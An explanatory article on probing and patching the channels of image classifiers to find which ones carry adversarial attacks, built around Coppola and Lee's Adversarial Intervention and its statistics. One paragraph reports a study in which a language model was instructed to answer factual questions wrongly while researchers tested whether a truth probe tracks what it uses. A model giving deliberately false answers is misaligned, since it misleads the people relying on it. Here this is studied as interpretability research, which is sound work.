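# Perturbing internal channels of a neural network to find which learned features it relies on

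## Channels, features and interventions

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer computes many quantities from those of the layer before. Nobody decides in advance what these quantities represent; training adjusts the network's weights until the outputs are mostly right, and the quantities come to represent whatever helped. Researchers therefore have to find out afterwards which quantities produce a given answer or mistake. One method, called an intervention, is to overwrite some of them during a run, let the rest of the computation continue, and see how the output changes. The central example here comes from *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, in which Coppola and Lee (2024) overwrite parts of an image classifier with values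 from a copy of the same image that was subtly altered to mislead the classifier.

### From pixels to logits

A grayscale image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel. A convolutional network processes the grid with kernels, small blocks of weights that slide across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products.

*Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, works through a small example. The image has six rows and eight columns. The middle four columns are black (0) and the others white (1), so every row reads 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1. The kernel is one pixel high and two wide, with weights 1 and −1, so it subtracts from each pixel the one to its right. Sliding it along a row gives 0 1 0 0 0 −1 0. The resulting map is a channel that marks vertical edges, with 1 where white turns to black, −1 where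 black turns to white and 0 everywhere else.

Real layers also add a constant, the bias, to each sum and then apply a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With a ReLU and no bias, the channel above keeps the left edge of the black band and loses the right one. A second kernel with weights −1 and 1 would recover the right edge in a separate channel.

The next layer takes all these channels as its input, and each of its kernels has a separate slice of weights for every one of them. In formula, channel *k* of the new layer is

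$$Y^{(k)}_{i,j}=\sigma\Big(\sum_{c}\sum_{u,v}F^{(k)}_{c,u,v}\,X_{c,\,i+u-1,\,j+v-1}+b^{(k)}\Big)$$

where *c* runs over the incoming channels, *u* and *v* run over the positions in the kernel, *b* is the bias and σ the nonlinear function. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) illustrates this with two incoming maps, three outgoing maps and kernels three pixels square, which takes 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 weights. A kernel in the second layer could combine the left-edge and right-edge channels into a detector for dark vertical bars. Since every outgoing channel draws on every incoming one, a change to a single channel can spread through the whole next layer.

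The network's final output is one score per class, called a logit, and it picks the class with the highest logit. Softmax converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. Logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "truck" become probabilities of about 88, 12 and under 1 percent. The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus that of its rival. If "cat" is correct and "dog" is the rival, the margin is 2, and the decision flips when it falls below zero.

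Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the difference between logits as the main metric for interventions. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability of that answer by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so probabilities exaggerate some effects and hide others. However, an intervention that merely damages the network tends to bring all the logits closer together, which also moves their difference towards zero, so they advise looking at the separate logits as well.

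### Neurons in a language model

Most language models are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers, a vector, for each token, to which successive blocks add their results. Attention blocks move information between tokens. MLP blocks (short for multilayer perceptron) work on each token separately, in two steps:

$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x),\qquad \text{output}=W_{\text{out}}\,a$$

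Each number in the hidden activation *a* is a neuron. Neurons are a language model's closest equivalent to channels, though a neuron gives one number per token while a channel gives a whole map. The second matrix multiplies the neuron's value by a fixed column of weights, and the block adds the product to the token's vector. The neuron affects the rest of the network only through this addition.

### What a channel stands for and what the network does with it

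A feature is a property of the input that the network has learned to compute, such as an edge, a patch of fur, or the fact that a sentence is in French. A channel need not correspond to a single feature. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) offers that correspondence as a first intuition, but explains that training makes the channels useful jointly and doesn't force each to be meaningful alone. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, collected the images that most strongly activated single units of a network, then did the same for random mixtures of units, and the second collection looked as coherent as the first. This is evidence against assuming that features correspond to single units, although it rests on judging extreme images by eye and leaves open whether single units matter more to the computation. It is also common for one neuron to respond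 to several unrelated concepts, as Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) describe in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, so overwriting that neuron disturbs all of them.

A channel may clearly track a property that the network does not use. A channel's content is what its activity represents, and its use is what later layers do with that activity. A network relies on a feature if changing its internal representation of that feature would change its output on ordinary inputs, so reliance requires both content and use.

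A network may not use a distinction that can be read from its neurons. Suppose two MLP neurons have the same column *w* in the second matrix. The block then adds (*a*₁ + *a*₂)*w* to the token's vector, so the later layers receive only the sum. If the neurons take the values 3 and 1 on sentences about cats, and 1 and 3 on sentences about dogs, anyone who inspects them can tell the two kinds of sentence apart without error, yet the later layers get 4*w* in both cases. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls a direction like this, where one neuron's value rises as the other's falls by the same amount, causally disconnected. Setting either neuron to zero would still change the output, so an effect from a neuron does not establish that the network uses the particular distinction somebody has noticed in it.

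Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found something similar in a trained network. They trained a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each as a token, to count between one and ten black shapes. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the count from the vector of a single token. In the last layers, probes could predict the total count from a token on an object with over 90 percent accuracy, but replacing that token's vector with one from an image with a different count didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, probes predicted the count poorly from object tokens, yet replacing one of those vectors could change the answer from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that by the last layers, attention no longer carries information from the object tokens to the special token that delivers the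 answer. The experiment tested tokens rather than channels, but channels can also hold information that the network no longer uses.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues were also the first to report that a change too small to notice can make a classifier mislabel an image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe such adversarial examples as inputs with small but intentionally worst-case perturbations. Formally, the altered image must lie within a fixed distance ε of the original and receive an incorrect label.

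Most of the damage comes from choosing the worst-case perturbation rather than a random one. In one test with handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise that the digits were hardly readable, and the network still classified 51 percent of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to networks behaving almost linearly, and simple arithmetic makes that plausible. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of them with weights of size 0.01, and an attacker can shift each number up or down by 8/255, or about 0.03, the limit that Coppola and Lee use for images of this size. Random shifts mostly cancel and typically move the score by less than 0.02, but if every shift has the same sign as its weight, the score moves by nearly 1.

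Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that untrained convolutional networks, with random weights, have adversarial examples at close to the smallest possible distance. A single step along the gradient, which describes how the output responds to a tiny change in each input number, is enough to find one. The proof covers networks of fixed depth whose layers do not widen much and whose activation functions are smooth, which excludes the ReLU. Still, the result implies that a channel can pass on an adversarial change without holding any learned feature.

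Three attacks appear in the experiments:

- Auto-PGD, by Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, follows the gradient towards higher error within a fixed distance of the original, halving its step size when progress stalls.
- The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, uses gradient descent to search for the smallest change that lifts the logit of a chosen wrong class above the rest.
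- HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, works from predicted labels alone, and estimates a gradient direction by testing which random nudges change the label.

Auto-PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack need the model's gradients; HopSkipJump does not.

### Observing and intervening

An adversarial image alters many channels of the first layer at once, because they all take the same pixels as input. Coppola and Lee object that earlier work measures how channels react to an attack but doesn't identify which of them make the network fail. Ranking channels by how much they change would have the same limitation.

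Suppose a network has two channels, *a* and *b*, and a margin equal to 3*b* − 1. On the clean image both channels equal 1, so the margin is 2. On the adversarial copy *a* rises to 11 and *b* falls to 0, so the margin is −1. Across a thousand such images, the change in *a* would accompany every failure and be ten times as large as the change in *b*. But writing the adversarial value of *a* into the clean run leaves the margin at 2, while writing in the adversarial value of *b* lowers it to −1 and flips the decision.

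The philosophical version of this idea is interventionism, which Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* takes from James Woodward. On this view, *X* is a direct cause of *Y* if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y* while everything else stays fixed. Biologists can rarely hold everything else fixed, but it is easy in a neural network because the experimenter has access to every intermediate value. Millière and Buckner illustrate the limits of probes with block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

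How much this matters in practice varies. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B, a language model they instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. They split the model's activations into about 16,000 components and ranked them by how heavily the probe weighs them, then by how sensitive the model's True/False margin is to them. Only 12 components appeared in both top hundreds. Removing components in both top hundreds flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed, compared with 6 percent for components that ranked high only for the probe and 1 percent for random ones. When they ranked components on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the gap shrank to 12 percent against 8.5. The probe was therefore a poor guide to what the model uses, though better than chance.

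### What to write into a channel

An intervention needs a replacement value, and the choice of value fixes the question.

| Replacement value | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Zero | Does the output depend on this channel's signal at all? |
| The channel's average over a dataset | Does the output depend on how the channel varies from input to input? |
| Its value on another input | Does the channel carry the difference between these two inputs to the output? |
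| Its value on an adversarial copy of the same input | How much of the attack's effect can pass through this channel? |

Ablation replaces a channel's activation with zero or its average. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, zero has no special meaning for most activations. If a channel's activation is normally around 5, zero is outside the range the later layers usually receive, so the damage may come from the unusual value rather than the missing information. The average is closer to the channel's normal activations.

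Patching replaces a component's value with its value from another input, which makes it more selective than ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". Ablating a component can hurt this answer if the component handles the landmark, the English language or the fact that a place name should follow. Patching from "The Louvre is in" keeps the language and grammar the same, so only components that deal with the landmark change the answer when patched. Patching from the Italian version of the prompt would identify those that deal with language.

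Cirillo and colleagues used a network that correctly labelled one recording as rain and another as a vacuum cleaner. They ran it on the rain recording but replaced the output of the first MLP block with that block's output from the vacuum cleaner recording. The vacuum cleaner logit rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the label changed. Replacing only the second block's output, or only the third's, also changed the label, so a label change from replacing one block's output does not show that the answer is stored only in that block.

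Swapping in channels from an adversarial copy of an image is a special case of patching in which the two inputs look the same to a person. They differ by a pattern that an algorithm chose for its effect on the output, rather than by something a person can name, such as the difference between the Colosseum and the Louvre. The swap therefore identifies channels that can carry the failure, regardless of what they represent. Mixing a few adversarial channels with clean ones may also produce a combination that no image would produce.

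### Corrupting and restoring

Patching can go in two directions. In noising, an experimenter replaces part of a clean run with values from an altered input to see what breaks the right answer. In denoising, she replaces part of a corrupted run with values from the clean input to see what restores the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show that the two methods are not symmetric.

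If the output is right only when components A and B are both right (an AND gate), corrupting either one breaks the answer, so an experimenter can find both by corrupting one at a time. If both are corrupted, restoring A alone doesn't repair the answer, because B is still wrong. If either component is enough (an OR gate), corrupting A alone has no effect on the answer, because B is still right. An experimenter who only corrupts components one at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters. If both are corrupted, restoring either one repairs the answer.

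Corrupting a component tests whether its clean value is necessary to keep the behaviour, and restoring it tests whether that value is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Each result holds only when the rest of the network is in the state used for the test, which is clean for corruption and corrupted for restoration. Sufficiency is also easy to overinterpret when components work in sequence. A late component's clean value already contains the results of everything before it, so restoring it can repair the answer by itself even though the network needed the earlier components to compute that value.

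Sources differ in how they use the labels "sufficient" and "necessary". *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, follows the same convention as Heimersheim and Nanda. A figure caption in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a widely read review, instead ties corruption to sufficient components and restoration to necessary ones. The two conventions may be compatible, because if corrupting component A leaves the answer intact, component B must have been sufficient without it. The direction of the swap is a more reliable guide to what an experiment tests than the label.

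Coppola and Lee's procedure, Adversarial Intervention, copies channel values from an adversarial run into a clean run. If copying three channels makes the classifier fail, then corrupting those three is enough to cause failure while the others stay clean. This doesn't show that the full attack needs them, because the attack also alters other channels, and those changes might cause failure too. Testing whether it needs them would require restoring the three channels to their clean values during the adversarial run and checking whether the correct label returns.

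## Swapping adversarially perturbed channels into a clean run

Coppola and Lee start with a trained convolutional network, an attack, and test images that the network labels correctly. Because they use only these images, any mistake after a swap comes from the swap. They then choose a layer to study, which in all three of their networks is the first convolutional layer. This layer has 16 channels in two of the networks and 32 in the third.

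### The procedure

For each image, the procedure has five steps:

1. Split the network at the chosen layer. The first part, *g*_A, turns the image into that layer's channels, and the second part, *g*_B, turns the channels into logits.
2. Run the clean image *x* and store its channels *h* and logits *z*.
3. Attack the image by adding a small pattern η, run the first part on the result, and store the adversarial channels *h*′.
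4. Choose a set Φ of channels. Take those from *h*′ and all the others from *h*.
5. Run the second part on this mixture and compare the new logits and label with the clean ones.

A mask *m*, with one entry per channel, does the mixing in step 4:

$$h^{\Phi}=m\cdot h+(1-m)\cdot h',\qquad m_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } i\in\Phi\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With four channels and Φ = {2, 4}, the mask is (1, 0, 1, 0), so channels 1 and 3 keep their clean values while channels 2 and 4 take their adversarial values. Each mask entry multiplies a whole map, so a channel is either entirely clean or entirely adversarial.

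The output equals the clean output when Φ is empty and the output of the full attack when Φ contains every channel, because the second part of the network receives no other input. This holds only if everything that flows from the image to the output passes through the split. Many image networks, including the ResNet-20 that Coppola and Lee use for one dataset, have shortcuts that carry values past some of the layers. The first layer comes before all of these shortcuts, but applying the method deeper in the network would require splitting it at a point that no shortcut bypasses.

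*PatchLens* (2026) classifies patching as causal mediation analysis, which traces an effect through an intermediate variable. Coppola and Lee say their framework is loosely inspired by structural causal models, a formal theory of cause and effect, but they do not use the formalism.

### Four measures

Two of the measures describe a set of channels. The average effect on logits (AEL) is the Euclidean distance between the logits before and after the swap, averaged over the images. The average effect on accuracy (AEA) is the share of images that the network gets wrong after the swap:

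$$\mathrm{AEL}_{\Phi}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g_B(h)-g_B(h^{\Phi})\rVert_2\big],\qquad \mathrm{AEA}_{\Phi}=1-\Pr\big(\hat y^{\Phi}=y\big)$$

where *y* is the true label and ŷ with the superscript Φ is the label after the swap. If a swap changes the logits for "cat", "dog" and "truck" from 5, 3 and 0 to 4, 4.5 and 0, the distance is √(1² + 1.5²), or about 1.8. If the picture shows a cat, the image also counts as an error.

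The other two describe a single channel *j*. They average the set measures over all sets of a given size *k* that include *j*:

$$\mathrm{AEL}_{j}^{k}=\frac{1}{|\Omega_{j}^{k}|}\sum_{\Phi\in\Omega_{j}^{k}}\mathrm{AEL}_{\Phi},\qquad \mathrm{AEA}_{j}^{k}=\frac{1}{|\Omega_{j}^{k}|}\sum_{\Phi\in\Omega_{j}^{k}}\mathrm{AEA}_{\Phi}$$

Here Ω with the indices *j* and *k* is the collection of those sets. For *k* = 1 there is only one set, so the channel's score is the effect of swapping that channel alone. For larger *k*, the score also includes the effects of the other channels in each set.

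The number of sets of *k* channels out of *n* is

$$\binom{n}{k}=\frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}$$

The paper's formula for the number of sets has *n* rather than *n*! in the numerator, which would give far less than one set. The correct formula gives 560 sets of three from 16 channels, with each channel in 105 of them, and 35,960 sets of four from 32 channels, with each channel in 4,495. The second part of the network has to run once for each set and image, so testing all 560 triples on a thousand images takes 560,000 runs. Sixteen channels have a manageable 65,535 non-empty sets, and Coppola and Lee tried every size. Thirty-two channels have over four billion, so they stopped at sets of four.

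### Movement under attack and causal effect

There is a much cheaper way to rank channels, which is to measure how far the attack moves them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, average the absolute change in a channel over its *d* positions and over *N* pairs of clean and adversarial images:

$$\sigma_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert h_i(x)-h_i(x')\rVert_1$$

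They call this neuron sensitivity, although by "neuron" they mean a whole channel. Computing it for every channel in the network takes only one clean run and one adversarial run per image.

Movement alone does not identify the channels that make the network fail, so Coppola and Lee compare small sets of the same size. If swapping one set often makes the network fail and swapping another rarely does, the first set is more responsible for the failure.

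For small changes, calculus shows how movement and effect are related. If *M* is the margin and *p* runs over the positions in a map, then

$$M(h^{\Phi})-M(h)\;\approx\;\sum_{i\in\Phi}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_{i,p}}\,\big(h'_{i,p}-h_{i,p}\big)$$

The term in brackets is the movement, and the derivative in front of it is the response of the rest of the network. Neuron sensitivity leaves out the derivative and discards the sign of the movement. In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) divide channels into those that raise the score of a class when they become more active and those that lower it. They found that in an ordinarily trained network, clean images mostly activate the first kind, while adversarial images amplify the second. An equal increase in two channels can therefore have opposite effects on the score of the correct class.

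*One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020) takes the reverse approach and defines a neuron's sensitivity by the smallest change to its output that makes the network misclassify the image, whether or not any attack would move the neuron that far. Suppose an image has a margin of 2 and the network responds linearly. Channel A has to change by 5 to flip the answer, and the attack changes it by 1. Channel B has to change by only 0.5, and the attack changes it by 0.4. If both changes are in the harmful direction, A lowers the margin by 0.4 and B lowers it by 1.6, although A moves more than twice as far.

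The approximation above is called attribution patching, which *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes as a first-order estimate of the effect of patching. It is much faster than trying every set of channels, since one gradient covers all of them. But it is a sum over channels, so it cannot reveal interactions between them. It can also miss an effect entirely, because a ReLU that outputs zero on the clean image has a gradient of zero even if the adversarial values would switch it on. Swapping the channels and running the rest of the network avoids both problems.

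Zhang and colleagues compared how far each channel moves with its contribution to the wrong answer in the last layer before the logits, calculated as the channel's activation times a weight. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the rank correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 depending on the class, with an average of 0.43. This supports their conclusion that the two are linked, but a correlation of this size still allows for many channels that move a lot and contribute little. The comparison is also imperfect because the contribution is calculated from the channel's whole activation on the adversarial image, including the part already present on the clean image.

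They also multiplied the 10% of channels that moved most by a factor below 1. Accuracy on clean images collapsed by the time the factor reached about 0.7, while doing the same to an equal number of other channels had little effect. So the channels that move most do tend to matter. This may be partly because neuron sensitivity isn't scaled by a channel's normal activity. Channels with large values have more room to move, and shrinking them by a fixed proportion also removes more.

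Researchers still describe attacks by how they shift activations. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) compares clean and adversarial activations layer by layer, and counts the neurons that rank among the most important on the adversarial image but not on the clean one. Their share reaches 30 to 40 percent in the middle layers and drops in the last one or two, just before the network produces its wrong answer. The count is useful for describing how an attack spreads, but it evidently doesn't measure how much harm these neurons do.

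### Errors can jump when effects simply add

When an intervention changes several channels at once, accuracy is a poor guide to whether they interact. Suppose the clean margin is 2, swapping each of three channels alone lowers it by 1.2, 1.0 and 0.3 respectively, and these effects add exactly, so there is no interaction.

| Channels swapped | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Right |
| 1 | 0.8 | Right |
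| 2 | 1.0 | Right |
| 3 | 1.7 | Right |
| 1 and 2 | −0.2 | Wrong |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | Right |
| 2 and 3 | 0.7 | Right |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −0.5 | Wrong |

No single swap flips the label, and the only pair that does is channels 1 and 2. That pair flips it because the separate effects of the two swaps, 1.2 and 1.0, add up to more than the 2 needed. Someone who looked only at the labels might wrongly conclude that the two channels have a special joint effect.

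The same thing happens across many images. Suppose the three effects are the same for every image, but the clean margins are spread evenly between 1 and 3. Swapping channel 1 then causes errors on 10 percent of the images, swapping channel 2 causes none, and swapping both causes errors on 60 percent. Swapping channel 3 alone causes no errors, but swapping it along with the other two raises the error rate from 60 to 75 percent. So a jump in errors doesn't prove that the channels interact.

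Heimersheim and Nanda warn that, in language models, accuracy can make one component look like the only one that matters because it happens to push the output over the threshold, while others that contribute about as much appear to do nothing. They consider accuracy suitable for confirming that a set of components is enough for a task, but prefer continuous measures for finding those components. In their experience, most patching effects are roughly additive in the logits, so additivity is a sensible default assumption.

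An experimenter can test for interaction by comparing the joint change in the margin with the sum of the single changes. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) made a similar comparison by restoring several neighbouring MLP layers of the language model GPT-2 XL together, and then one at a time. The largest joint effect was typically at least 20 percent bigger than the largest sum of single effects, across several metrics and ways of corrupting the prompt.

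With more than two classes, the choice of rival matters too. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) uses a common definition in which the rival is the wrong class with the highest logit. For example, if the logits are 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 3 for "truck", one swap might raise "dog" by 1.5 and another might raise "truck" by 1.5. Each swap alone cuts the margin from 2 to 0.5, and so do both together. The joint effect on the margin is half the sum of the single effects, even though the swaps' effects on each logit are additive. Fixing the rival in advance, for instance as the class that the full attack produces, avoids this mismatch.

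### What an unsigned distance hides

AEL is continuous, so it doesn't have the threshold problem, but it is a distance and ignores the direction of a change. A swap that lowers the correct logit by 1 scores the same as one that raises it by 1. Adding 1 to all ten logits of a CIFAR-10 classifier gives a distance of √10, or about 3.2, although neither the label nor any of the probabilities changes. Zhang and Nanda recommend the difference between two logits partly because it cancels the effect of a component that raises the logits of all candidate answers equally.

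The label can flip only if the logits move by at least the margin divided by √2. With a margin of 2, for example, the shortest way to a tie is to lower the correct logit by 1 and raise the rival by 1, which is a distance of √2. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves this bound and shows that it cannot be improved. A movement above the bound may or may not flip the label. The bound applies to individual images, not to an average. An AEL of 1 could mean that every image moved by 1, or that a tenth of them moved by 10 and the rest did not move.

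AEA doesn't supply the missing sign, because all the images start out correctly labelled and a swap can only lower accuracy or leave it at 100 percent. If a channel's adversarial value supports the right answer, AEL still counts the change as an effect, and AEA for that channel alone is zero. Such channels are quite possible, because an attack only has to make the total effect harmful. Zhang and Nanda ran into a similar limit when looking for attention heads (units within an attention block) that work against the right answer. Their altered prompts had already cut the right answer's probability to 3 percent on average, so restoring a harmful head could hardly lower it further. Measuring probability missed one of two known harmful heads, while measuring the logit difference revealed both.

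A signed measure for Adversarial Intervention is easy to construct from the margin:

$$F(\Phi)=\frac{M(h)-M(h^{\Phi})}{M(h)-M(h')}$$

This score is the fraction of the full attack's damage that the swap reproduces. It is negative if the swap raises the margin, and above 1 if the swap does more damage than the full attack. If the full attack takes the margin from 2 to −3, the three channels in the example score 0.24, 0.20 and 0.06, and the first two together score 0.44. Dividing by the full damage makes it easier to compare attacks of different strengths.

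Recent work on models that combine images and text uses ratios of this kind for swaps in the opposite direction. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) writes values from an original chart into a run on an altered chart and reports the share of the margin gap that this restores. *Where To Look?* (2026) writes clean activations into a run on an image with random noise and measures how much of the lost image-caption similarity returns. Both papers allow ratios below 0 or above 1.

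### Why averaging over sets preserves the ranking

Coppola and Lee report that the ranking of channels stays fairly stable as they swap larger sets. Simple addition would produce much of this stability, so it is only limited evidence that some channels are vulnerable regardless of what happens to the others.

Let *e*_i be the effect of swapping channel *i* alone, and let the effect of a set be the sum of its members' effects. Take all sets of size *k* that contain channel *j*. The other *k* − 1 places go equally often to each of the other *n* − 1 channels, so each of these appears in a fraction (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1) of the sets. The average effect for channel *j* is therefore

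$$A_j=e_j+\frac{k-1}{n-1}\sum_{i\neq j}e_i$$

Now subtract the same expression for another channel *l*. All the remaining channels cancel. What is left is *e*_j − *e*_l from the first terms, minus the fraction (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1) of the same difference, because *l* is among the companions of *j* and *j* is among the companions of *l*:

$$A_j-A_l=\Big(1-\frac{k-1}{n-1}\Big)\,(e_j-e_l)$$

The factor is positive whenever *k* is smaller than *n*, so the gaps between channels shrink but their order stays the same. In the three-channel example with sets of two, the averages are 1.85, 1.75 and 1.4. The gap between channels 1 and 2 falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the gap between channels 1 and 3 falls from 0.9 to 0.45. For 16 channels, the factor is 0.87 at *k* = 3, 0.6 at *k* = 7 and 0.07 at *k* = 15. At *k* = 16 there is only one set, so every channel has the same average.

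Coppola and Lee attribute the difficulty of isolating one channel in larger sets to interactions between channels. Interactions may contribute, but the gaps would shrink even without them, because the method averages the total effect of each set. If effects add, averaging only what channel *j* adds to each set, as Shapley values do, would give exactly *e*_j at every set size.

The stability is only partly built in, though, because the derivation requires effects that add, and AEL is a distance, which may not add. Suppose swapping three channels one at a time changes the margin by −2, −2 and +3, and the score is the size of the change. The third channel ranks first with a score of 3. In pairs, the first two channels score 4 together, but either one paired with the third scores only 1. The third channel now averages 1 and the others 2.5, so the ranking has reversed even though the signed effects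 add exactly. Real interactions could also reorder channels, for example if two were harmless alone but destructive together. A stable ranking is some evidence against strong effects of this kind, but not evidence that the channels act independently.

### Testing whether two channels differ

To check whether the differences between channels are due to chance, Coppola and Lee compare channels in pairs. For channels *j* and *l*, they compare the sets that contain *j* but not *l* with the sets that contain *l* but not *j*. They drop sets that contain both, since these cannot distinguish the two channels. With triples from 16 channels, each channel belongs to 105 sets, 14 of which also contain the other, so 91 remain on each side. Dropping the shared sets also removes the shrinkage. Every other channel now occurs equally often on both sides, so if effects add, the averages differ by the full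 *e*_j − *e*_l.

They then apply the Wilcoxon rank-sum test to the AEL values. (The formula in their appendix has AEA, but the surrounding text shows that they mean AEL.) The test pools the 182 values, ranks them from smallest to largest and adds up the ranks on one side. If the choice between *j* and *l* made no difference, each side would have about half of the total. The p-value is the probability that a random division of the values would be at least as lopsided. They count anything below 0.05 as significant. Single swaps give only one value on each side, which is too few for the test to be useful.

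The test assumes independent observations, but these are dependent. Each set on one side is paired with a set on the other that has the same companions, and each companion appears in many sets. Ignoring the pairing can hide a real difference. If effects add, the two sets differ by the same amount and in the same direction in all 91 pairs. But when that amount is small compared with the variation among companions, the two groups of values overlap almost completely and the test detects no difference. A test on the differences within pairs would detect it.

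Significant results also need careful interpretation. Sixteen channels form 120 pairs, so even a valid test at the 0.05 level would flag about six of them if no channels differed. All the values come from one trained network and one collection of images, so a low p-value is evidence only that two channels of that network differ over the sets tested. A network retrained from different starting weights might not have a similarly vulnerable channel.

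## What happened when one, three or more channels were perturbed

Coppola and Lee ran their swaps on three networks. The first is a small network with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The other two are standard designs, ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and EfficientNetV2 trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection.

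| Dataset | Network | Channels in first layer | Accuracy on clean test images | Auto-PGD limit per pixel value (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 3 and 7 | Small CNN | 16 | 98.92% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 16 | 92.27% | 8/255 |
| Imagenette | EfficientNetV2 | 32 | 96.07% | 8/255 |

Auto-PGD, the main attack, reduced all three networks to zero accuracy, which is normal for networks not trained against attacks. The swaps used only new images that the networks had labelled correctly, so a loss of 19 percent means 19 of every 100 correct answers became wrong.

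### From one channel to seven

On CIFAR-10, swapping the single most harmful channel reduced performance by 19 percent. The most harmful triple reduced it by 98 percent and a few others by more than 90 percent, but most of the 560 possible triples had little effect. The channels with the largest average effects in triples were also the most harmful when swapped alone.

Perturbing any single channel did little harm to the digit network, and it took sets of about seven to reduce its accuracy by more than 70 percent. Coppola and Lee suggest that the task is simple and the learned features are redundant. In EfficientNetV2, perturbing some sets of four channels, an eighth of the first layer, reduced accuracy by more than half. They had expected redundancy there too, because that layer is twice as wide as the digit network's.

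The jump from 19 to 98 percent on CIFAR-10 could occur even if the three channels do not interact and their effects simply add. For example, the clean margins might follow a normal distribution with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3.4, and swapping each channel might lower every margin by 5. Swapping one channel would then flip 19 percent of the images, two channels 72 percent and all three 98 percent. Coppola and Lee do not report margins, so their results do not show whether the effects add.

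The 98 percent figure means that the worst triple left the ten-class network right only 2 percent of the time. A network that guessed at random, or always gave the same answer, would be right about 10 percent of the time on evenly mixed images. The swapped values must therefore have pushed images away from their correct classes, which general damage to the network would not do. The same reasoning applies to the digit network, where guessing would be right half the time and the worst sets of seven left it right less than 30 percent of the time. It does not apply to the loss of 19 percent from a single channel, or to the loss of just over half on Imagenette.

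The results for larger sets suggest that more than three channels of ResNet-20 matter. Suppose only three were vulnerable and the network broke only if at least two of them were perturbed. Then 40 of the 560 triples could break it, which fits the finding that few triples do much harm. Of the 11,440 sets of seven, 4,576 could break it, or 40 percent. But Coppola and Lee found that most sets of seven had large effects, although some had almost none. Either more channels are vulnerable or the smaller effects of the others add up.

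### Attacks that stop at the boundary

Coppola and Lee also attacked ResNet-20 with the Carlini and Wagner attack, which reduced its accuracy to 0.37 percent, and with HopSkipJump, which reduced it to 1.86 percent. Copying three channels from these attacked runs into a clean run had little effect on accuracy. They had to swap almost all of the 16 channels to cause losses as severe as those from the worst Auto-PGD triples. They conclude that these attacks spread their perturbations over more channels than Auto-PGD does and disrupt the network by a different mechanism.

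A simpler possible explanation is that the attacks differ in how far they go past the point where the label changes. The Carlini and Wagner attack and HopSkipJump both search for the smallest change that flips the label, so they tend to stop just past that point, whereas Auto-PGD keeps increasing the error. Suppose an image has a clean margin of 2 and the Carlini and Wagner attack lowers it to −0.1. A swap then has to reproduce 95 percent of that reduction to flip the label. If Auto-PGD lowers the margin to −18, a swap needs to reproduce only 10 percent. Two attacks could therefore distribute the reduction over the channels in the same proportions, yet flipping the label could require swapping nearly every channel for one attack and only three for the other.

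The effects on the logits fit this explanation. For sets of one, three and seven channels, Coppola and Lee compared the average logit change each set produced under the three attacks. The effects differed in size, but their correlations across attacks were very high, so the sets that moved the logits most under one attack also did so under the others. Comparing the fraction of each attack's total damage that a set reproduces would test the explanation directly.

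The agreement between attacks suggests that the ranking depends more on the network than on the attack. It doesn't show that the top channels are especially vulnerable to adversarial changes, because a channel that amplifies every change in the image would rank high under all three attacks and might rank high under random noise too.

### Do large kernels make channels vulnerable?

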